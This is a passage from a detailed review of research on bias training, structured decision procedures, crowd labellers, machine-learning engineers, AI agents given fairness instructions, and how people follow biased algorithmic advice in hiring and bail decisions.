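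These data are observational, so they can't show that training failed or that assigning responsibility worked. A company might buy a course because employees have just sued it, and women might leave because of whatever led to the lawsuit. Another might appoint a diversity manager because its chief executive already intended to promote more women. Following the same workplaces over time accounts for stable differences between companies but not for changes like these. Chang and colleagues call the 2006 study correlational and say it suggests training may have mainly negative outcomes, which their own trial didn't find.

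Later research by Dobbin, Kalev and a colleague suggested that managers resist programmes that try to control them, so both company trials, Chang's course and Arslan's videos, were voluntary. Neither trial compared voluntary with compulsory training, though, and the advice to avoid compulsion still depends on observational evidence.

### Training compared with structured procedures

An employer can also change how its recruiters make decisions, rather than trying to change how they think. Merla, Gabbert and Scott (2025), in *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, reviewed 38 studies of these two approaches. They counted a result as strong if the intervention clearly reduced bias in decisions across the whole sample. Changes to the decision process had strong results in 14 of 18 studies, compared with 7 of 18 for attempts to change the decision-maker.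 The other two studies combined the approaches and had no strong result. The same team advises professionals to strengthen the decision process first and add practical training where they can, in *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*, a summary for CREST, a British security research centre.

The procedures work in different ways. In one experiment, teachers graded Black and White pupils' work differently when they gave a general impression, but not when they used a detailed rubric. In another, male evaluators preferred male applicants unless they had to decide how much each criterion mattered before seeing any applications. Without that step, an evaluator can give the most weight to whichever criterion favours the man, such as experience or education. In hospitals, a standard protocol for managing labour reduced caesarean rates among Black patients and improved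 their babies' health, with no harm to other patients.

The count of 14 to 7 overstates the case because seven of the 14 strong results come from a single article on how to display candidates. Without that article, the counts are 7 of 11 against 7 of 18, a gap that chance could easily produce. It is also unclear whether the displays make people fairer. Evaluators picked more minority candidates when the screen grouped the majority candidates together and listed the minority ones separately, but they picked fewer when the layout was reversed, so a company could use the method to steer choices in either direction.

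Asking evaluators to shortlist six people instead of three put more women on the list but didn't change who got the job.

Half of the review's 38 studies took place in highly artificial conditions. Only two, those of the hospital protocol and the Californian police training, had strong results in real professional settings. The review doesn't include the New York trial or Chang's, whose mostly null results would have made training look less effective.

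A procedure is also easier to keep using than training. The hospital protocol added no time per patient, while the police course took about 12 hours and needed a simulator and trained instructors. A rubric on the application form stays in place from year to year, though a manager can ignore it.

Formal procedures don't remove institutional bias if the rules themselves are biased. A rubric that awards points for attending meetings after five o'clock would penalise parents even if it were applied consistently to everyone. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020) recommends practices that take people's identities into account rather than formal evaluations that ignore them. This recommendation may be compatible with rubrics, since an employer could score applicants by fixed criteria and still check whether the criteria exclude one group.

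In a randomised trial, *Undoing disparities in faculty workloads*, O'Meara, Jaeger and colleagues (2018) helped university departments revise how they assigned and rewarded work over 18 months. Afterwards, professors in those departments were more likely than before to report fair practices and conditions. But self-reports from people who took part are weak evidence that workloads became fairer.

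### What a null result can mean

A trial may find no effect because the course was weak, because the outcome was too noisy, or because the theory behind the course was wrong. Worden and colleagues consider all three possibilities for New York. The eight-hour course left little time for practice, and only a little over half the officers would have passed if the survey had been an exam. Arrests also depend on the offence, the complainant's wishes and how the suspect behaves, which could hide a small improvement. And the researchers know of no evidence directly linking officers' implicit bias to disparities in enforcement. If the disparities have other causes, even training that eliminated implicit bias wouldn't reduce them.

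A hiring trial could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could give recruiters matched applications that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. They would randomly assign some recruiters to no course, some to an ordinary course, and some to a longer course in which recruiters practise until they can use the strategies reliably. A fourth group would get no course but would see applications with names and other signs of gender removed.

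Removing the names must remove any bias that the names cause. So if untrained recruiters favour the men's applications and the trial can't detect an improvement even in the fourth group, which sees no names, its measure is too noisy to judge a course. If the longer course narrows the gap and the ordinary one doesn't, the ordinary course was too weak. If recruiters use the strategies correctly and still favour men as much as before, the strategies don't work for this decision. If the gap closes on the matched applications but the company's real hires stay the same, that would suggest the real disparity arises elsewhere, perhaps in where the company advertises.

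Researchers testing an intervention should first check whether untrained recruiters show any bias. In seven of the studies that Merla and colleagues reviewed, there was no bias without the intervention, so those studies provided little evidence of whether it worked.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose untrained recruiters invite 30% of the men and 25% of the otherwise identical women, and a course halves the gap by raising the women's rate to 27.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the number of applications needed for each sex in each group is about

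$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sum p(1-p)}{0.025^2} \approx 10{,}000$$

where the sum runs over the four invitation rates (men and women, trained and untrained). That makes about 40,000 decisions just to compare one course with no course, assuming each decision is independent. A course that removed the whole gap would need only about 10,000. Few employers make that many hiring decisions in a year, so most would have to pool their data or ask recruiters to score applications on a finer scale than yes or no.

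## Experiments with labellers and engineers

Trials of bias training should be easier to run with labellers and engineers than with recruiters, because recruiters make far fewer decisions. A labeller can rate 60 pictures in a quarter of an hour, and one engineer's model can score 20,000 job applicants in seconds. Researchers can also give everyone identical material and compare the results exactly. Few researchers have run such trials, though, and one of the few with labellers asked about what robots look like, which has little practical importance.

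### Robot labellers read a fact sheet

In *Giving Robots a Voice* (2024), van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues aimed to help engineers choose a voice that suits a robot's appearance. To find words for how robots look, they showed British adults photographs of 175 robots. Ten people in turn saw each robot, suggested words for it and scored the words others had suggested. The researchers picked 40 words from these suggestions and from earlier studies, then asked new participants to rate the robots on them. These participants tended to describe female-looking robots as young, playful, cute and friendly, and male-looking ones as assertive, functional, complex and intelligent.

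To test whether training would weaken these stereotypes, the team repeated both stages with people who had first taken a bias test, seen their results and read extracts from the White House fact sheet on implicit bias. The training added about seven minutes to the session.

| Stage | Untrained | Trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting words | 73 people | 78 people | One of the 40 words would have changed ("modern" in place of "functional") |
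| Rating robots | 298 people | 202 people | The pattern of associations between words was very similar (r = 0.91) |

The team calls the bias test an IAT, but it differed from the timed sorting task. Participants made 30 choices, each time seeing a word such as "dynamic" or "obedient" above photographs of a man and a woman and pressing a key for the one that fitted better. Anybody who wanted to look fairer after the training could have chosen more evenly, but the team found no significant change.

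The paper does not describe random assignment to training. The team recruited the trained groups separately, from the same website and under the same rules, so they were probably similar to the untrained groups. But an unnoticed difference could have hidden a small effect of the training.

The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two tables of correlations rather than the ratings. Each table shows how strongly the ratings for each pair of words are associated, for instance whether people who see a robot as female also see it as cute. If training had halved all these associations, the correlation between the two tables would still have been 1. The 40 words also make 780 pairs, most of which have nothing to do with gender ("clear" and "unclear", for example), so a few gender stereotypes could have weakened substantially without lowering the overall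 correlation much.

Other changes to the study affected the pattern more. The match with the original table was 0.85 when untrained people rated 175 different robots, and 0.04 when the team replaced the human raters with CLIP, an OpenAI model that links pictures to text.

The training may have been too slight to have any effect. Participants correctly answered an average of six out of eight questions about the fact sheet, which van Rijn and colleagues take as a sign of careful reading. At least some of the questions were true-or-false, and if all of them were, guessing would have given an average of four. The instructions for suggesting words also asked for people's impressions of each robot, so someone who had read about implicit bias and still thought a robot looked cute was following the instructions by writing "cute".

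Robots are a poor substitute for people in other ways too. As van Rijn and colleagues point out, a female-looking robot may really be cuter because its designers made it fluffier. Only 13% of the robots looked female, so the associations with "female" depend on about 23 pictures. Nobody loses a job when a labeller calls a robot passive, so labellers may try less hard to be fair than they would when judging a person. The trial gives some reason to doubt that a short fact sheet changes labels, but a trial using photographs of real people or their writing could have a different result.

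### Workers with opinions about the topic

Crowd workers who judge political writing have a more obvious source of bias, their own opinions. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju designed a way to measure this bias in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Workers read statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two on each side of each topic. They label the wording of each statement as biased or neutral, using a written guide with examples, and then give their opinion on each topic. If people who oppose abortion label "an abortion is the murder of a human baby" as neutral more often than people who support it, their opinions are affecting their labels.

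Hube and colleagues suggested three remedies: making workers aware of their biases, balancing the opinions of the workers who label each statement, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. In their follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), they found that workers with strong opinions tended to produce biased labels and that this bias could be reduced.

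A reminder is more likely to work here than in a course on implicit bias. The worker already knows what she thinks about abortion, and the guide defines biased wording, so she can check her label against that definition. A recruiter may not notice an uneasy feeling about an applicant, and has no written definition of a good impression. So even if reminders worked on political opinions, that would not show that they work on implicit bias.

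The other two remedies don't require workers to change. A company that records its workers' opinions can assign equal numbers of workers from each side to every statement. This would cancel out opposite biases, but not a bias that both sides share.

### Seven versions of one labelling task

Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, changed the task instead of training the workers. They randomly assigned 949 American crowd workers to seven versions of the task. Each worker read short profiles of real defendants from the COMPAS data, including their race, and estimated how likely each was to reoffend within two years. The researchers chose the profiles so that equal numbers of Black and white defendants had reoffended. The table shows how much higher the predicted reoffending rate was for Black defendants than for white defendants, in percentage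 points.

| Version of the task | Gap |
|---|---|
| Give one estimate | 1.3 |
| Then consider reasons for the opposite answer, and revise | 3.6 |
| Then judge an identical defendant of the other race, and revise | 6.5 |
| Then think for at least 15 seconds, and revise | 1.6 |
| Then see what most earlier workers predicted, and revise | 3.9 |
| Then see a model's prediction, and revise | 3.8 |
| Learn after each estimate whether the person reoffended | 3.6 |

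These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Workers who gave a single estimate treated the two groups almost equally, so the other versions had little bias to remove. The version that asked workers to judge the same defendant with a different race is the closest to a lesson in bias awareness, since it draws attention to race in every case. It had the largest gap, though this may also be due to chance. A second experiment, with 910 workers and a set of profiles in which Black defendants had reoffended more often, also found no clear effect on fairness.

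The results were different for a few difficult profiles. Earlier researchers had shown each of the 1,000 profiles to ten Black and ten white people, and on 17 of them the two groups' predictions differed by at least 50 percentage points. On all 17, each group was more lenient towards defendants of its own race. With so few people per profile, chance alone would produce some gaps that large, but in both directions. Duan and colleagues gave eight of these profiles to every worker in the first experiment. Most of the workers were white, and those who gave a single estimate were much more likely to predict that the Black defendants would reoffend.

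The researchers had built the model so that it wrongly predicted reoffending about equally often for both races. On these profiles, workers who saw its predictions had a smaller racial gap than those who saw other workers' predictions ($d$ = 0.57). The difference was slightly larger for the racial gap in how often workers missed people who did reoffend ($d$ = 0.64). Seeing the model's predictions also worked better than considering the opposite answer or imagining a defendant of another race. But the paper reports no significant difference between workers who saw the model's predictions and those who gave a single estimate, so some of the contrast may come from the other methods doing badly.

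The workers also took a short test of whether they stop to check an intuitive answer. Those who scored higher made more accurate predictions but, to the researchers' surprise, less fair ones. This raises doubts about courses that tell people to slow down and think. *Automating Automaticity*, however, reports evidence in favour of such advice. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on people's more automatic behaviour were more biased, and an audit found bias against groups other than the user's own in Facebook's News Feed, where people react to friends' posts fairly automatically. Careful thought may help someone who would otherwise click on whatever looks familiar, but it may do less for a worker who is already weighing a defendant's race as evidence.

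People who design labelling tasks can try to prevent some of these problems. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) adapted a 12-item checklist from business psychology for them to use. They also reviewed three years of papers from a crowdsourcing conference and found that researchers typically hadn't considered workers' cognitive biases as a source of poor data. The checklist puts the responsibility on the client, as Miceli and colleagues recommend, but the paper's case study on labelling search results can't show that it makes labels fairer.

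### Four hundred engineers and one prediction problem

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the best experiment on engineers so far. About 400 engineers each built a model to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills. Each engineer then applied their model to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions in all.

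Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was a graded assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Another 60 were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Help |
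|---|---|---|
| Representative data | A fair sample of the population | None |
| Biased data | A sample that fits stereotypes about who is good at maths | None |
| Reminder | The same biased sample | A non-technical reminder about possible bias |
| Reminder and guide | The same biased sample | The reminder, plus a short paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

The data were biased because of who was missing from them. Suppose half of 1,000 women would score 300 on the test and half would score 200, for an average of 250. If a sample includes all 500 low scorers but only 125 of the high scorers, the women in it average 220. Every score in the sample is correct, but a model trained on it will tend to predict scores that are too low for women.

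The guide explained ways to repair such a sample. One is to make each high scorer count four times, which restores the average to 250:

$$\frac{4 \times 125 \times 300 + 500 \times 200}{4 \times 125 + 500} = 250$$

It's hard to know to use four, because the missing women aren't in the file. An engineer has to work it out from something else, such as how many women in the population have a degree compared with how many in the sample do. If nothing in the data is related to who went missing, reweighting can't fix the problem.

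### Measuring bias by changing one word

Cowgill and colleagues tested the finished models partly by giving them pairs of people who were identical except for gender. If a model predicts 280 for a male accountant and 268 for a female accountant with the same age, education and career, the 12-point difference must come from gender. The method resembles a résumé experiment with randomly assigned names, but it avoids the problem that a name may also suggest age or class.

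A model can pass this test and still be unfair. If it ignores gender but predicts scores that are too low for nurses, it will underestimate many women while giving both members of each matched pair the same score. An accurate model can also fail the test if men and women with the same listed details differ on average. The researchers therefore also compared the predictions with the real scores, which few employers could do.

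The engineers were rewarded for accuracy in a representative population, students with grades and freelancers with prizes, according to *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the registered plan for the experiment. For the students, the researchers also randomly varied the accuracy needed to pass and the extra credit for doing better. An engineer who corrected the biased sample would therefore tend to get a better grade or prize.

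Ordinary work often rewards engineers who don't correct for people missing from their data. At the warehouse company, the test data comes from the same payroll files as the training data, so an engineer who made that correction might get a worse test result. A reminder or guide that worked in this experiment could easily fail there.

### Better data, reminders and an unread guide

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data built less biased models, and about a third of the benefit came from their behaviour: they spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the incentives. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that engineers are more willing to work an extra hour with good data because it achieves more. A company that offers a bonus for accuracy but supplies a poor sample may therefore gain little from the bonus.

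The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance, not bias. The difference matters because a prediction's average squared error has two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a group of models scores women 12 points too low on average, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average squared error is $12^2 + 20^2 = 544$. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 16 points, the average squared error drops to $12^2 + 16^2 = 400$, an improvement of 26%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reminder had worked, even though the models still score women 12 points too low on average.

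Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and the models built with the guide were worse than those built with the reminder alone. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated in their plan that programmers might not understand new techniques, or might ignore or misapply them. The success of those who understood the guide is also hard to attribute to it, because they chose to apply it, or were able to, and may have been better engineers who would have built less biased models anyway.

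I would expect working code to do better than a paper about methods, but that needs its own trial.

 A company could test this by giving one group of engineers the guide and another a tool that reweights the sample for them.

The published summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. With about 100 engineers in each condition, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed smaller benefits. Cowgill's CV (2026) lists the experiment only as a 2020 conference paper, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

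### Whether biased programmers write biased code

Many people who work in AI think their own biases are a large part of why AI systems are biased. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), an interview study, one professional said, "We cannot talk about bias in AI without talking about bias in ourselves." The study treats practitioners' cognitive biases as a root cause of biased systems. Interviews can show that practitioners believe this, but they can't establish whether it's true.

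Cowgill and colleagues had their engineers take an implicit association test (IAT) on gender and careers. They found no evidence that low scorers, women or members of minorities wrote less biased code than other engineers.

The experiment would probably have missed a link of typical size between IAT scores and behaviour. Even if all 400 engineers took the test, it could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.14 or more, and the average in Kurdi and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.10. The result for minorities is even less certain, since only about 5% of the engineers, or roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino. The experiment does make it unlikely that the link is strong enough to justify choosing engineers by their IAT scores.

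The task also left little room for personal bias. The researchers had already decided what to predict, chosen an objective test as the target and selected the data. At CarCorp, decisions of this kind determined who would get a loan. The experiment treats biased data and biased programmers as separate causes, but in a company somebody collects the data, and may collect it from whoever is easiest to reach. The researchers also decided how unrepresentative to make the biased sample, and the data would have had a smaller effect if the sample had been more representative.

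However, two male engineers' prediction errors were more likely to be correlated with each other, so averaging their models removed less error than averaging a man's and a woman's. Voting among labellers likewise helps less when they make the same mistakes.

This is better evidence for diverse teams than the interviews by De Souza Santos and colleagues, because it measures errors instead of beliefs. But the benefit came from combining predictions mathematically. A real team usually builds one model together, and a woman's different approach helps only if her colleagues adopt it.

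Men in the experiment were more likely to make the same mistakes as one another, but they did not write more biased code than women. VentureBeat corrected the headline and text of its article about the experiment because it had misinterpreted the results.

### AI agents given a reminder

AI agents can now build machine-learning models, and researchers have begun giving them the same kinds of help. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) reports preliminary results for agents whose instructions ranged from no mention of fairness to specific methods for treating people of different skin tones fairly.

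A general request to be fair had no visible effect on an agent called AIDE, and none of the models it then built included a fairness check or correction. When the instructions specified how to measure fairness, AIDE measured it properly and tried to improve it in three of seven attempts. When the instructions specified methods, AIDE used them in every attempt, often by giving more weight to rarer skin tones, but the models didn't become fairer.

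Another agent responded to the general request by reweighting the outcome categories, which had nothing to do with skin tone. When given specific methods, it reweighted by skin tone in two of seven attempts, and the resulting models did little better than guessing for people with the darkest skin.

Most of Cowgill's engineers failed to follow the guide, while AIDE followed its instructions but still made no progress. One possible reason is that reweighting can't add information the data lacks. If a dataset has very few pictures of dark skin, counting each one ten times doesn't give the model any new ones. Seven attempts per instruction are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the results are a reason to check what an agent has built.

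### A workshop on anchoring

Teaching people about a bias can work when the bias is easy to spot. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, studied anchoring in 410 developers at their companies. The researchers showed the developers a low or a high figure before they estimated their own productivity on a project. Some of the developers had already attended a workshop on biases in judgement that covered anchoring.

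Among developers who hadn't attended the workshop, the figure had a very large effect ($d$ = 1.19). A typical person who saw the high figure gave a higher estimate than about 88% of those who saw the low one. Among developers who had attended, the effect was 0.72 and that share was about 76%. Attendance was associated with a roughly 40% smaller effect, but a good deal of the bias remained.

Anchoring suits this kind of teaching unusually well because the misleading number is on the page, the developer makes one estimate, and admitting that a number swayed her doesn't make her a bad person. Students in the habit-breaking course, by contrast, had to notice a fleeting reaction to somebody's race and accept that they had it. The workshop result therefore supports the idea that awareness can help people correct a judgement, but it's weak evidence that a course on implicit bias would do the same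 for labellers.

Misleading cues can also sway language models that advise software engineers. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (2026) compares models' answers to paired versions of the same dilemma. In one pair, the versions differ only in whether they mention that an approach had succeeded before. Models' answers shifted systematically when a prompt contained such cues. The researchers propose making a model set out the relevant general principles before it answers. A developer who has learned to ignore an anchoring number may still get advice skewed by it if she includes it in her question.

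### Errors that nobody looks for

Engineers' expectations can also bias a system, even when no stereotype about a group is involved. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There Must Be an Error Here!*, tested this on candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The candidates did a coding task that made a simple mistake easy, and the researchers randomly varied whether the mistake would lead to an expected or an unexpected result. Candidates caught the error almost 20% more often when the result was unexpected.

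Over many projects, this would leave a company with more errors that match its engineers' expectations than errors that contradict them. Suppose 200 errors occur, half producing expected results and half unexpected ones. If engineers catch 50% of the errors behind expected results and 60% of the others, 50 and 40 remain, so 56% of the remaining errors match the engineers' expectations.

At the warehouse company, a data scientist might expect applicants who live far away to quit sooner. If a coding error exaggerated this pattern, she would have less reason to look for the mistake because the result would match her expectation. An error that made distant applicants look more reliable would probably send her back to her code. This difference could harm the same neighbourhoods each time, even if she doesn't think badly of anyone. The experiment involved job candidates working alone. Colleagues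 who review each other's code may catch more errors, though they may share the same expectations.

Telling engineers about this tendency might help, but Ferman and Finamor didn't test that. A company could instead have a second person check the code before anyone sees the results, or run it first on made-up data with a known answer, so that the amount of checking doesn't depend on whether the results are surprising.

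## How people act on a model's advice

Even if the warehouse company's screening model is accurate, its recruiters could still treat applicants unfairly when they act on the scores. Companies often point to the person who makes the final decision as a safeguard. After Obermeyer and colleagues found bias in the health-care algorithm, the company responsible replied that the algorithm's recommendation was "just one of many data elements" used to choose patients, as Albright (2024) recounts in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. This defense holds only if people notice bad advice and correct it as readily for one group as for another.

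### How a sound model can lead to unfair decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Researchers call the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, algorithm aversion. Suppose an applicant left her last job after three weeks because the warehouse burned down. The model has only the length of the job, so it gives her a low score. A recruiter could correct this by reading her file, but won't if they trust the score. If one group has more short jobs with good explanations, that trust harms the group even though the model used its data well.

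People can also override a model selectively. Suppose the model recommends 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally good women. A recruiter looks through the rest and adds 12 men but only 3 women, so 52% of the men and 43% of the women get interviews. An audit of the model would find no gap, and these interview rates would still pass the four-fifths rule.

Finally, organisations have to decide which score leads to which action, and they often keep old rules after conditions change. The company may have set its cut-off at 70 when it had ten applicants for each job. If it now has two for each job, and most people who live far away score between 60 and 69, it will leave jobs empty while turning away people the model correctly rates as fairly likely to stay.

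### Screening résumés with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow racially biased hiring advice. They recruited 528 Americans online and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, then chose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

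A separate group of people gave the other four similar ratings for their qualifications. Participants had to pick three, so they always chose two men of one race and one of another. The researchers measured how often the two were White.

Everyone first chose without advice. They then saw three scenarios in random order, one with neutral advice, one with moderately biased advice and one with severely biased advice. Green ticks and red crosses showed what an AI supposedly recommended, though no AI was running. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the preferences of three real language models, which had favoured White names over Black ones in about 92% of tests. They also reversed these preferences for some participants. Severe bias meant recommending both men of one race and neither of the other.

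The table shows how often the advice and the people each favoured the White candidates. High-status jobs included nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| Advice | High-status: AI | High-status: people | Low-status: AI | Low-status: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
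| Moderate bias against White men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the model's advice was moderately biased, people's choices showed no statistically significant difference from it. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones.

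These percentages are the share of selections that contain two White men and one other candidate, not the share of interviews that went to White men. At 90.4%, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others has a 55% chance. The second figure is 58% of the first, far below the four-fifths threshold. Even the moderate bias for high-status jobs gives a ratio of 71%.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, interpret the results as evidence of a serious threat to people's ability to make their own decisions. A milder interpretation is possible, because the candidates were about equally good and participants gave up very little by following the tick. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose a worse candidate because an AI recommended him. Each person also saw severe bias only once, and a recruiter who saw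 the same pattern every day might become suspicious.

The participants had no stake in the outcome either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave crowd workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while studies of experts doing realistic work found a much weaker effect or none. But recruiters who have already read dozens of applications may not be very motivated, and employers use these tools to choose among similar candidates.

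### Who followed the advice

Participants also took an IAT that measured how strongly they associated White people with status words such as "capable" and "skilled". On average they made this association, but individual scores didn't help explain who followed biased advice, and neither did hiring experience or familiarity with AI in hiring. However, a supplementary analysis found that IAT scores helped slightly to predict choices. Earlier research on IAT scores and behaviour suggests a weak relationship at best.

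The result for familiarity is weak evidence about whether an AI course would help, because Wilson and colleagues measured familiarity with one question, about how much people had heard or read about employers using AI to hire. Someone who had read a dozen enthusiastic articles could have answered "a lot".

People who rated the advice as good or important tended to follow it more. But they gave these ratings after making their choices, and someone who has just followed a recommendation has a reason to call it good. Even among people who called the advice poor, the chance of favouring White men was about 45 percentage points lower when severe advice favoured non-White men for high-status jobs than when there was no advice. This estimate is very uncertain, because only 8% of participants called the advice poor, which leaves roughly ten people in that condition.

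Among people who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of 4 points when it fitted common stereotypes and 49 points when it contradicted them. Perhaps people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. If so, a course that teaches only well-known stereotypes would leave recruiters unprepared for a model with an unusual bias.

### Whether taking an IAT first made a difference

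The researchers randomly assigned people to take the IAT either before or after screening résumés. They report that people who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. This seems to be the result most relevant to training.

The regression coefficients in the appendix imply that the 13% is in percentage points, so a 50% chance would rise to 63%, rather than to the 56.5% that a relative increase would give. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0 points and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was a 12.6-point fall in the preference for Asian men for low-status jobs.

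University of Washington publicity for the study says that "bias dropped 13%", which doesn't match the paper. The researchers measured a shift in choices for certain groups and jobs, and never calculated a 13% reduction in overall bias. The shift would have lowered an Asian man's chances of being chosen as an usher. Since the candidates were equally qualified, a shift away from the stereotype reduces bias only until the two groups have equal chances.

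The statistical evidence is also weak. The effect of task order differed between high-status and low-status jobs (p = 0.006), but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant. That p-value applies to the first scenario, before participants had seen any AI recommendation, because the regression uses choices made without advice as its baseline. A separate test found no clear evidence that the effect varied with the kind of advice (p = 0.62). The experiment doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' claim that an IAT can make people more resilient to biased recommendations.

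Participants also received no training. The instructions described the IAT as a test of speed and accuracy, and nobody got a score or an explanation of bias. Sorting faces by race and words by status may have made people think about stereotypes, or guess the study's purpose and choose accordingly. They also saw the résumés within minutes of the test. In Lai's experiments, exercises that lowered IAT scores stopped working within hours or days, so an employer would need to know whether this effect lasts a week.

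### Checking an AI's labels

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how well labellers check an AI's suggestions. They had 2,784 American crowd workers extract greenhouse-gas figures from tables in company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly found by an AI, and judged whether the figures were correct. The researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers.

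The researchers randomly varied three things: whether workers who rejected a figure had to supply the right one, whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

Workers who had to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion understandably rejected fewer, since accepting took one click and rejecting meant searching the table. They also let more of the AI's errors through. Beck and colleagues describe this as lower engagement. But the same workers also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy didn't clearly differ in a regression that included other factors, so the extra work changed which mistakes people made more than how many.

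An employer may care a great deal about which mistakes reviewers make. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43% on these seven tables, but would score 95% with an AI that was wrong one time in twenty. A manager who looked only at accuracy could mistake that person for a careful reviewer. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the wrong ones, so that reviewers don't create more work for themselves by finding errors.

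Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Workers who had viewed AI more favourably a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate. Only 1,230 of the workers had answered the attitude questions. The study didn't assign attitudes at random, so it can't show that making people more sceptical would improve their work. Performance also differed between demographic groups. Workers aged 35 to 54, for example, were more accurate than younger ones.

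The largest differences were between kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. A general warning about AI would probably do little to help workers catch this last kind, because a worker has to know the rule to see that the AI has broken it. The same may be true of social bias. A labeller who doesn't know that a phrase is friendly in African American English has no reason to reject an AI's label of "toxic".

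### Judges and risk scores

Courts provide evidence from real decisions with serious consequences. In Kentucky, judges decide whether a defendant must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. A points system estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version used from March 2011. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw only these labels.

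In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The scoring system stayed the same, so judges had no better information. Albright compared the change in these cases with the change in high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about half. She suggests that the law protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release.

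The recommendation depended on existing risk bands. A defendant with 12 points who couldn't verify a local address got two more, which made him high risk, so he lost the recommendation. Yet a manager at a bail charity told The Intercept (2020), a news site, that her homeless clients return to court when the charity helps them.

The new recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants, after accounting for their risk scores. The economist Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for White defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

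But when Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically clear. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Suppose, for example, that two judges each grant release without money bail to 30% of defendants. After the law, the first judge raises this to 50% and the second stays at 30%.

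| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, 50% released | 900 | 50 |
| Second judge, 30% released | 300 | 200 |
| Overall share released | 45% | 34% |

Each judge treats Black and White defendants identically, but the law has produced an 11-point gap between the two groups. This is institutional bias in the sense used here, and a course on unconscious stereotypes might not reduce it. Albright couldn't establish why the judges responded differently, but she suggests that a lenient recommendation may offer them less political protection in racially mixed places.

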